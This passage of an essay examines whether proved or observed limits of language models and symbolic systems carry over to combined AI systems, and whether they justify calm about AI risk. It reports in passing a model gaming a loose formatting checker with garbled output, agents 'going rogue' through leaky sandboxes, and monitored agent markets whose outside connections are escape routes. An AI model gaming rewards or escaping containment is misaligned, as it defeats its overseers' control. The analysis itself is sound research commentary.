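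Early estimates had put the work at 1,000 to 3,000 person-years, so the effort was about as large as planned. But Lenat had also predicted that Cyc would eventually be able to teach itself by reading text and running experiments, and it never could. It did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing from an organizational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that such people know each other. Even for jobs like this, staff first had to interview experts and enter what they learned.

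### Rules as checkers and tools

Brittleness matters much less in a checker, which needs only the rules of one narrow subject and is supposed to reject anything that breaks them. Checking can also be far easier than solving. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but a program can verify the result just by checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

Training reasoning models depends on this difference, because the checking program only has to compare a final answer with the known one or run the model's code against a set of tests. The language model earns rewards often enough for RL to work, and the checker provides them without a person having to grade every attempt. Critics had good reason to call all three components insufficient, but each makes up for a weakness in another.

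Symbolic programs also help after training. Zhai's agents, for example, sent queries to a fixed keyword-search program and reasoned about the results. AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model with a rule-based geometry prover.

But a checker enforces only the rules its designers thought to include. When Tang's team used a loose formatting rule in one experiment, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule, which gave credit only if the model stopped after answering, fixed the problem. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

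### Parts that researchers dropped

The critics could not have tested these combinations because one of the necessary components did not exist yet. Similarly, the proved limits of the perceptron, an early neural network, applied to a single layer but not to several. The delays varied widely. About eight years passed between LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake and the release of o1, and more than half a century passed between Dreyfus's report and the reasoning models. This history is therefore not enough to show that a missing component will arrive soon.

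Some components have also not survived, and forgetting them can make the pattern here look like a law. Image recognition once relied on feature extractors that engineers designed by hand to pick out useful details of a picture. LeCun's *Deep Learning* slides show trainable layers replacing them. GRPO omits the "critic", a second network that an earlier RL method used to estimate how well an attempt was going. Tang and colleagues report that hand-designed tricks for encouraging good reasoning became redundant in their trillion-parameter model. In his 2017 slides, LeCun called generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce data that another cannot distinguish from real data, "extremely promising" for learning to predict the world, but his current design, JEPA, does not use them.

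Cyc belongs on both lists. Researchers found a new use for explicit rules as checkers, but today's leading models learned much of their common sense from ordinary text rather than from Lenat's millions of handwritten statements. In all these cases something else replaced the part that researchers dropped, though Cyc's replacement took more than thirty years to arrive.

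## The view that these limits are a reason for calm

LeCun is probably the best-known person who both doubts language models and sees little danger in AI. In 2023 he told reporters in Paris that machines would not outsmart people for many years and called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023). He still had "zero concerns" in October 2026, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In Seoul that month, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and mostly reproduced what people already know, except in mathematics and software.

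One of his reasons has nothing to do with language models. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from 2023, he said that the desire to dominate comes from being a social species with a hierarchy, not from being intelligent. Orangutans, he said, are smart and have no such desire. If he is right, that is reassuring about any AI, including an AGI built entirely from a language model. (The usual answer is that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal, without any urge to dominate.)

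Four other arguments do depend on the limits of today's systems, or at least on AGI not being here yet.

### If language models stall

The most direct argument is about timing. Many alarming forecasts assume that language models will keep improving as they have so far, so they lose their main support if these models cannot reach human level. For example, in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that further scaling should produce human-level systems, and that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

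A pseudonymous writer, eggsyntax, gave a careful version of this argument in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024). It has three conditions:

1. Language models are fundamentally incapable of certain kinds of reasoning.
2. Scale will not fix this, at least over the next couple of orders of magnitude (about a hundredfold).
3. Scaffolding and tools do not adequately work around it.

If all three hold, dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. As eggsyntax argued, an AI that can't schedule a meeting with its fellow conspirators can hardly carry out a coup.

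This version fills most of the gaps in the popular argument by accounting for help from other components. Its conclusion is also modest, since it does not cover how long a breakthrough would take, whether the result would be safe, or what harm systems short of AGI could do.

In June 2024 there was decent evidence for the first condition. Language models did badly on Chollet's puzzles, on scheduling problems, and on Blocksworld, a classic test of planning how to rearrange a pile of colored blocks. They failed almost completely when researchers disguised the Blocksworld problems with odd vocabulary, so that one object might "feast" another. This suggested that the models were relying on familiar examples.

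The evidence did not last long. A reader soon found errors in the scheduling paper. Then o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, where the previous best was 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised ones, where the previous best was about 4%. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax raised every estimate:

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
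|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on Blocksworld and Chollet's puzzles as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Language models alone solve 85% of the puzzles before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) solves 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

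The last row matters most for the argument. It implies that eggsyntax saw a 35% chance in June, and a 20% chance in November, that the current approach would fall short of original AI research even with help. These were rough guesses, and eggsyntax was not willing to bet on the original 65%. The first post had named GPT-5 as an informative future test, but eggsyntax raised the estimates because of o1-preview, well before GPT-5 existed. Eggsyntax still treated the question as open and planned further research on it.

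A later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, says that eggsyntax now considers the question answered and sees "no fundamental architectural limitation" that would stop language models from reaching AGI. It gives them an 80% chance of getting there, provided that data and computing power don't run short. One reader had objected that success on toy problems does not show that a model can cope with the real world, which is close to LeCun's view. But anyone relying on the argument today needs better evidence for the first condition than it started with.

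Byrnes, who doubts that language models will suffice, accepts that if that evidence turns up, it would justify some calm about the very near future. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote in April 2023 that people who share his doubts could feel "pretty good" that transformative AI would not arrive that year, and probably not the next. He thought they should be increasingly uncertain about later years, because 10 or 20 years is enough time for researchers to invent and refine techniques that don't exist yet. A commenter on eggsyntax's first post suggested that a missing ingredient could even bring powerful AI sooner than Aschenbrenner's trend lines imply, if small systems that had it could compete with much larger ones.

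Byrnes also thinks the limits of language models matter for policy. He expects a pause on giant training runs to backfire if transformative AI needs new algorithms, because researchers would put more effort into finding them. He guesses that, with the right algorithms, a model no bigger than GPT-4 would be plenty. He would rather persuade researchers not to publish the ideas that matter most, though he doubts this would delay transformative AI for long.

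Sarah Constantin is one of his two examples of people who confuse doubts about language models with doubts about the danger. She argued in a 2023 post that AGI was not coming soon, but withdrew much of it a year later. In *Rethinking AI*, she explains that she had expected the necessary advance to come from a few mavericks whom nobody would fund, since working outside the prevailing approach looked like "career suicide". She had also thought that robots trained with AI made no business sense, but then investors put $675 million into Figure AI, a robotics company. She now believes that anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better approach will get to try it.

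Her change of mind supports Byrnes's point that people will look for whatever is missing, but it also makes her a less clear example than he suggests. He quotes her agreeing that AGI would kill everyone by default, but in 2024 she wrote that she did not know what to expect from AGI and had not given the question much serious thought. She also said that, emotionally, she was still not worried.

The argument from timing therefore holds only in a narrow form. A real and lasting limit on language models would remove one major reason to expect AGI within a few years, but it would not show that AGI is decades away or that AGI will be safe when it comes.

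### Judging a machine nobody has designed

LeCun often compares AI to jet aircraft. He said in Paris that worrying about superintelligent AI now is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because turbojets did not exist, but engineers later made them very safe. CoinGeek quotes him calling the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody has a design that can learn even as well as a cat.

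He has a point about detailed rules. A safety standard written in 1930 would have covered propellers and piston engines, and much of it would have been useless for jets. People who write technical requirements for AGI today could easily make the same mistake.

But being unable to measure a danger doesn't mean that it is small. If nobody in 1930 could say how a turbojet might fail, they couldn't rule out failure either. We can also predict some things about AGI before anyone has a design for it. Byrnes argues that computers will eventually be able to run something like the brain's algorithms, perhaps 100 times faster than a person thinks and in a huge number of copies. We can't infer from this when it will happen or what such machines would do, but it is enough to show that the question is already serious.

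The history of aviation is also less comforting than LeCun suggests. TIME added an editor's note to his interview saying that the trial and error behind today's safety record killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one was limited and they had time to fix the cause before building many more planes, whereas LeCun's opponents fear an AI failure that nobody would get to learn from.

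His answer is that AI develops gradually and in many areas at once, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. If so, there will be time to examine each new design, and it is reasonable to wait for one. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, however, argues that the technology moves faster than the institutions that have to adapt to it, so existing systems alone cannot be relied on to make AI safe. The case for waiting therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will develop, which the limits of today's language models do not provide.

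### Safety by design

LeCun also expects the people who build advanced AI to make it safe. In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes dangerous answers less likely but does not rule them out.

He told TIME that his alternative is to hard-wire certain objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. This fits the planning systems he wants to build, which could use their world models to reject any plan whose predicted result breaks a rule. Users could not get around the rule with a clever request, which would be an advantage over today's chatbots.

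But the guarantee is only as good as the predictions and the rules. Suppose a kitchen robot must never bring a knife near a person. If it doesn't predict that a child will run around the corner, a plan that brings the knife near the child passes the check. A plan to carry a pot of boiling water over the child's head passes too if the rule mentions only knives. LeCun says writing these guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles writing laws. But people often find loopholes in laws, and a system that searches thousands of plans for the easiest way to reach its goal would be good at finding them.

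This argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about jets. LeCun told TIME that nobody has "a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet", and said in the same answer that he knows a way to make such systems safe. An engineer can decide in advance that a machine must have guardrails, but whether they will work depends on the design. If it is too early to call the machine dangerous, it is also too early to call it safe.

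Even if LeCun's company builds a safe design, a competitor could still build an unsafe one. In 2023 his answer was that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", which assumes that developers will notice the problem in time and that all of them will stop. According to The Next Web's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), he told Fortune that AI agents had recently gone rogue because of leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that are supposed to keep a program away from everything else. If he is right, the agents were not especially cunning, but their developers failed at a fairly ordinary piece of safety engineering, which gives some reason to doubt both assumptions.

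LeCun's approach may be a good one, and it deserves testing. But it is still a research proposal for making some future systems safe, which is a weak reason to worry less about other systems.

### Who has to make the case

The last argument is that the burden of proof falls on people who see a danger. Anyone can respond to a limit on one component by saying that some combination might overcome it. With 20 components there are more than a million possible combinations, so the claim can still be made however many of them fail. The same claim could be made about harmless things such as kitchen appliances. Policy should not be based on a worry that no evidence could count against, so people who see a danger ought to say which combination they mean and why it would work.

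The essayist Venkatesh Rao made a related complaint in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022). He compares forecasts of superintelligence to an argument for ghosts, which holds that since some things are solid and some are vapor, there may be something thinner still, called ectoplasm. He thinks terms like "general intelligence" are too vague to support a forecast. In his view, talk of a superhuman mind makes sense only if there is "something it is like" to be that mind, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argues that training on text and pictures from the internet cannot produce this, though training in a robot body conceivably could.

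Rao is Byrnes's other example. Byrnes complains that the essay treats the need for robot bodies as a triumphant conclusion, when people would obviously go on to build the robots. In fact, Rao's final section does consider AI with bodies and calls the idea "much more promising". Rao accepts that AI brings ordinary dangers, such as killer drones and faulty updates to self-driving cars, but he puts the chance that AI with bodies would lead to a distinctive safety problem, one beyond ordinary engineering, at about the same as the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. He gives very little argument for this estimate, and Byrnes is right that this part needed defending.

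Byrnes also has trouble meeting the demand for specifics. He says he has ideas about what language models lack, but he won't publish them because they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. That may be responsible, but readers can't check those ideas and are left with his general case that brain-like machines are possible and that people will keep trying to build them.

This argument holds up best of the four, but it does not fully justify calm. The claim that no combination of these parts will be dangerous covers the same million combinations, and it needs evidence too. The amount of evidence required should depend on the action proposed. A ban on AI research needs a strong case, while a week of extra testing before a product's release needs much less. Some warnings already meet the demand. If someone reports that a particular model with a particular set of tools can break into a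 company's network, other people can test the same combination.

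## The view that capability belongs to the whole system

People who test a model with a particular set of tools are treating capability as a property of the combination. Many engineers take this view for granted. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker gives a small example. A language model that miscounts the letter "r" in a word can still write a one-line program that counts it correctly. A better model could count the letters unaided, but he estimates that this would cost about a million times as much.

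Brooker works for Amazon Web Services, which sells systems built this way. One of them uses a language model to extract rules from a company's documents and facts from a chatbot's answer. A logic solver then checks whether the facts are consistent with the rules.

Hardly anyone would dispute that such combinations work, but people disagree about how far the idea extends. Three versions of it differ greatly in scope.

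### Marcus: the critic's remedy in use

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus wrote that researchers should see deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he said he had been arguing for thirty years that researchers should combine the neural-network and symbolic traditions.

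Marcus remained very doubtful about language models themselves. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that leading models failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus concluded that the chances of "models like Claude or o3" reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Brooker thought it mattered more whether systems built with language models could solve the puzzle, and he said they had been able to for several generations.

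In April 2026, Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model. His evidence came from source code that Anthropic had accidentally published a few days earlier, which Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). He cited print.ts, a long file of if-then rules, and in a post on X he also counted 53 symbolic tools in the code. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

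The file print.ts is a weak example. *Inside Claude Code*, a map of the source, shows that it runs the mode in which other programs call Claude Code, not the default mode for people who open it and type a request. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) identifies another file as the core of the program, a 1,729-line loop that takes the user's request, runs the tools Claude asks for and feeds the results back. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, lists the 486 branch points next to a lack of automated tests, which makes them look more like untidy engineering than a design principle, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess".

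The amount of code is not good evidence either. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 1.6% of Claude Code's source to be AI decision logic. Fluid Attacks, a security company, traces the figure to a community estimate and warns that it doesn't mean the AI is unimportant. The language model isn't in the leaked code, because Claude Code contacts it over the internet.

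An agent can score well with almost no if-then rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines, with little more than a loop, a prompt template, a record of the conversation, limits on cost and steps, and one tool, a command line. It scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in software projects. Claude Code scored 72.7%, but the two scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show which agent is better. The paper found that most of the extra code in larger systems serves other purposes, such as safety and the user interface.

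This counts against the claim that Claude Code is good because of its rules. It does not refute Marcus's broader claim, because a command line gives the model access to most of the ordinary software on a computer, and he counts ordinary software as symbolic. The model matters too, since GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 when both used the same standard scaffold.

Many people would say that the old dispute was instead about how a machine should reason. Cyc reasoned with explicit statements about the world, whereas a loop that runs a model's commands leaves the model to decide what to do. According to a University of Virginia course page, "The harness doesn't make Claude smart; Claude is already smart." (A harness is roughly a scaffold.) By Marcus's broad definition, even GPT-3 might qualify, because, as a reader commented under his essay, OpenAI was already using simple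 text matching to check its output for objectionable material.

Marcus has better examples than print.ts, such as AlphaGeometry, whose rule-based prover plainly does part of the thinking.

Marcus thinks AI companies have adopted his remedy, which matters for risk whoever won the old argument. When asked why he saw this as a failure, he replied that he didn't. He still says that Claude Code is not AGI and that AI also needs better knowledge, reasoning and world models. But he expects all of these to come "in time", and later in 2026 he took GPT-6 Astra's notes on the rules of games as vindication of symbolic world models. His 2025 verdict on "models like Claude or o3" is therefore a poor reason to feel reassured about what companies are building now.

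### Drexler: general capability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that general capability need not come from a single machine. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Translating a document qualifies, but making as much money as possible does not, because that task has no end.

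Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space. When a request comes in, the system could turn it into a list of numbers that marks its position, then find the service whose position is closest. If no tile covers that spot, a slower service trains a new system for the task. If that fails, a still slower service that uses more resources does AI research, trying new network designs and training methods.

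Because developing services is also a service, the collection can keep adding services it lacks. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". The whole collection could pass a test for AGI even if no single service ever did.

Drexler thought this would be safer than one powerful agent. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has, but its job ends when it delivers the text, so money or power would not help it. Developers can test a finished product before release, which is much harder with an agent that keeps rewriting itself. They can also limit the information each component has and which others it can contact, and have separate services check one another. He also argued that companies would have little reason to build a riskier agent if services could do everything useful.

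He did not think services would automatically be safe. People could use them to cause harm or to build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid. Interacting services could also start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it, and he thought this possibility needed more study.

Drexler's argument about incentives looks weaker now. In 2019, one network recognized faces and another translated languages, and he found it hard to imagine a single system that generalized across all human knowledge. Language models now cover a great deal of that knowledge, and companies have found general-purpose agents worth building. Drexler could reply that an agent fixing a software bug is still doing a limited task, and he always allowed for such agents. But OpenClaw, one of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, is a personal assistant that works across more than 20 messaging platforms.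 Drexler's safety argument applies less to such an assistant as people give it more freedom.

He was more accurate about structure. He expected neural networks to use conventional code for jobs such as physical modeling and symbolic mathematics, and current agents do run such code. Eight of the eleven systems can also divide work among several agents.

### Patchwork AGI: general capability that nobody planned

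Drexler mostly imagined people deliberately building and directing services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers how patchwork AGI might arise without anyone planning it. The researchers hypothesize that agents with complementary skills could together become general before any single agent does. They worry more about a system that arises by itself and goes unnoticed than about one built deliberately, because developers who set out to build such a system could include safeguards from the start.

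They illustrate how skills combine with a financial report:

- Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C reads the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
- Agent D runs code to analyze the trends.

Agent A then turns the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The example makes the idea clear but is weak evidence for it. The agents differ mainly in their tools, and if Agent A had a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter, it might not need the others. The hypothesis would be more interesting if a group could do things that no single agent could do with the same tools. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some ways this could happen. For instance, splitting up a long job can get around the limit on how much text one model can take in at once, and a scaffold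 designed for one field can make an agent better there and worse elsewhere.

They also make an economic argument. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialized ones might still cost slightly less. Demand would then create a large market of specialized models, with software to send each job to a suitable one. AGI would be "a state of affairs" in that market rather than a single machine.

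Lower cost is a good reason to expect many specialized agents, but it doesn't show that together they will have new abilities. A business that switches to a cheap specialist may save a lot of money, but the expensive model could usually have done the same work. New abilities would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from specialists trained on private data that isn't used to train general models.

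Agents also need a way to find each other and exchange work. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models with tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. The network will stay sparse if agents remain hard to connect, but if connecting them takes almost no effort, it could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

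By July 2026 this had partly happened. Barbaste and colleagues found that eight of the eleven systems they studied supported MCP, but only Google's Gemini CLI could act as an A2A server. They also examined Omnigent, a program from the software company Databricks that puts eleven coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, behind a single interface.

Tomašev and colleagues say a network of agents might become general gradually, as its agents gain skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns work to the agents. The necessary skills might already exist in agents that seldom work together. An orchestrator that could choose the right agent and tools for each step would make those skills usable all at once, even though no single agent had improved. Agents might even manage without an orchestrator by buying skills from one another.

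Some members of the network could be human. The researchers admit that this threatens to make the idea trivial, since a network that includes people can already do whatever people can do. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow or physical jobs.

### How anyone would know

A patchwork AGI might have no launch date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest calling a network general when it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive work. They would monitor three things:

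- how complex a task the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of capability
- whether some agents form stable, closely connected clusters, which could act as "intelligence cores"

They add that the change may be continuous, in which case the rate of growth could be more informative than any threshold.

These criteria would be hard to apply. The researchers do not say how wide a range is wide enough, and what an agent can do "alone" depends on which tools it has. Agents can also copy themselves or create new agents, so listing the members of a network could be difficult. Spotting a cluster would require records of which agents communicate with each other, and nobody has those for the whole internet.

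Tomašev and colleagues would therefore like agents to trade in a monitored market, separated from the open internet, with verified identities, tamper-proof logs and automatic pauses when activity looks dangerous. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI because overseers could watch the transactions between agents, whereas a model's internal reasoning is opaque. But they acknowledge that the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every connection to that world is a possible escape route. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw already operate outside any such market.

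The researchers report no experiments. They do not measure how much better a network performs than its best member or estimate how likely a patchwork AGI is. One of their reasons for doubting single agents is also out of date. They wrote that most models could not handle software tasks that take people three hours, but leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The hypothesis is about which comes first, and if individual models keep improving quickly, one of them could become an AGI before any network does.

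### People, organizations and the Moon

No single person could have built the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, but people working together did. Drexler makes the same point about companies. A chemical manufacturer needs experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and they can learn their jobs at the same time because the subjects have little to do with one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have further advantages. The agents could exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers.

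But the members of a space agency are people, and each of them can learn a new job or notice that something looks wrong. An agency with the same organization chart but whose members lacked these abilities would not have reached the Moon. If Chollet or Sutton is right about what language models lack, a network of language models could lack it too. Many of the network's agents might also be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a possible advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes and to miss them when checking each other's work.

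Organizations can make up for some weaknesses that all their members share. Nobody at a bank remembers every transaction, but the bank keeps records. Bookkeepers make mistakes, so they enter each amount twice and check whether the totals agree. Similar methods should help with a language model's poor memory or unreliable arithmetic. It is much less clear that they could give a network of models the ability to learn something really new if none of its members had that ability.

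Crediting a success to the whole system explains something only if it lets people predict what will happen when they change a part. In Brooker's example, removing the program should bring back the counting errors, while switching to a weaker model should make no difference as long as that model can still write the one line of code. By contrast, Drexler's model and the patchwork hypothesis describe how general capability could arise from many parts, but they don't predict which new tasks adding a particular part will make possible.

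A risk assessment often doesn't need to explain which component makes a system capable. If an agent can break into a bank's network, the bank is in the same danger whether that ability comes from the model, the command line or the loop that connects them.

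## Does a proved limit on one part hold for the whole?

Most claims that a component will never do something are based on experience or intuition, but a few are based on mathematical proof. The proved claims deserve more trust, because building a bigger model does not invalidate a sound proof. But a proof covers only the machine it describes, so a limit proved for one component may not hold once other parts are added.

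Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, observed that debates about the mind often depend on claims that "starting with nothing but" one thing "you can never get to" another. He wrote that such arguments are seldom anywhere near conclusive by a mathematician's standards. He and Marvin Minsky had tried to meet that standard for one simple kind of neural network. Their proofs were sound, but many readers drew conclusions that went far beyond what had been proved.

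### Exclusive-or

A threshold unit is a simple artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

No single threshold unit can compute this. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four possible inputs make four demands:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
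- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a is more than t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b is more than t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b is at most t.

The second and third demands make a + b more than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is also more than t. This contradicts the fourth demand, so no amount of training can meet all four.

Two layers of threshold units can compute exclusive-or, which is the same as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). In the first layer, one unit computes OR by outputting 1 when x + y is above 0.5, and another computes AND by outputting 1 when x + y is above 1.5. A third unit, in the second layer, subtracts the AND result from the OR result and outputs 1 when the difference is above 0.5.

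| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the three units can compute exclusive-or, and none ever will, but the network can.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied somewhat larger machines. Each has many small detectors that respond to parts of a picture, and one threshold unit that weighs their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector covers only a small area, no such machine can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

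Their proof uses the exclusive-or problem again on a larger scale. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the vote add up. If each change alone is enough to change the vote to "connected", both together must be enough too, and the machine gets the figure with both changes wrong.

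Minsky and Papert did not prove anything comparable about networks with several trained layers. They knew that extra layers removed the limit in principle, and wrote that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules". The difficulty was training. A simple rule was guaranteed to find the right weights for a single layer, if they existed, but nobody had an equally good rule for several. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they thought researchers should investigate.

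Many people nevertheless read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert later wrote that it had shown "something much less than this", though he admitted to some hostility behind the research. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the stronger reading took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. Some leading groups had already moved away from neural networks by the mid-1960s.

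Sixteen years after the book, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) described a way to train several layers. The procedure starts from the error in the output and works backward, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. It requires a smooth curve in place of the all-or-nothing threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The researchers could not guarantee that it would always find a solution, but in their tests it nearly always did. Developers still train language models with versions of this procedure.

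O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is harsh, since the two people who made it had asked others to test their hunch. But Papert was still warning in 1988 that neural networks "scale very badly", and that claim has also held up poorly.

### What a transformer can compute

Similar proofs exist for transformers. A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers however long the problem is. If the model has to answer immediately, it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, no matter how many it does in parallel.

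Two classes of problems help make this precise. TC⁰ (pronounced "TC-zero") contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, using gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority vote. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so these circuits closely resemble a perceptron with several layers. The larger class, P, contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

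A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model can write intermediate steps first:

| Steps written, for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can compute in one pass over the input |
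| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives an example that fits the third row: combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, such as a thousand shuffles of five cups. Researchers widely believe that this problem is outside TC⁰, which would mean that a model that has to name the final order immediately will fail once the list of shuffles is long enough. But if the model writes down the order after each shuffle, every step is easy. Each word it writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again, so the text serves as memory and the model can make as many passes as the problem requires.

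The negative results here are weaker than the one about exclusive-or. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed the question as open in August 2026. The results are also about inputs of unlimited length, so a particular model may handle every problem of the size people give it.

The positive results depend on assumptions too. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's arithmetic grow slowly with the length of the text, used an idealized form of attention, and slightly changed how a transformer rescales its numbers between layers. Later work has brought the theory closer to real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind in common use, can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much text they can generate. A Turing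 machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any program.

Whether extra computation helps depends on how it is arranged. If a thousand transformers answer at once and then vote, the system is only slightly deeper than one of them and is still confined to TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that a single long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones. People now use language models that write out their reasoning, and the TC⁰ limit does not cover such a model even when it works alone.

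A model can also use external memory. A limit on input length leaves a model with only finitely many possible inputs, which restricts what it can compute. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM, to an external memory and had it imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. He wrote one prompt for each state. In each cycle, a short program fetches the current prompt and inserts the symbol from the current position in memory. The model's reply specifies what to write there, which way to move and which prompt comes next.

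Schuurmans kept the connecting program too simple to do the real computing itself. He did not retrain the model, and he completed the proof by checking that it replied correctly in all 29 possible cases. The proof requires unlimited external memory, which no real system has. The prompts were also fragile. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if X, do Y, otherwise do Z". *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a language model can do the same without external memory if its chain of thought has no length limit.

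These results refute the claim that a language model with a memory cannot, even in principle, carry out some computation, but they are very weak evidence that it will do anything useful. In Schuurmans's system, the model acts as a table with 29 entries, and an actual table would have worked just as well. All the intelligence would have to come from the program that someone loads into the memory. Minsky and Papert made the same point when they said that building a universal computer from threshold units did not reduce the theory of programming to the theory of perceptrons.

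A proof that a transformer can solve every problem in P shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Papert reported that one early network needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn exclusive-or, even though a person can work out a three-unit network for it with a pencil in a few minutes. In 1969, Minsky and Papert had complained that it meant little to prove that a machine would eventually learn something, since it could do that by trying every possible setting. They wanted to know how long it would take. Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe connecting the theory to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge.

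### Compounding errors

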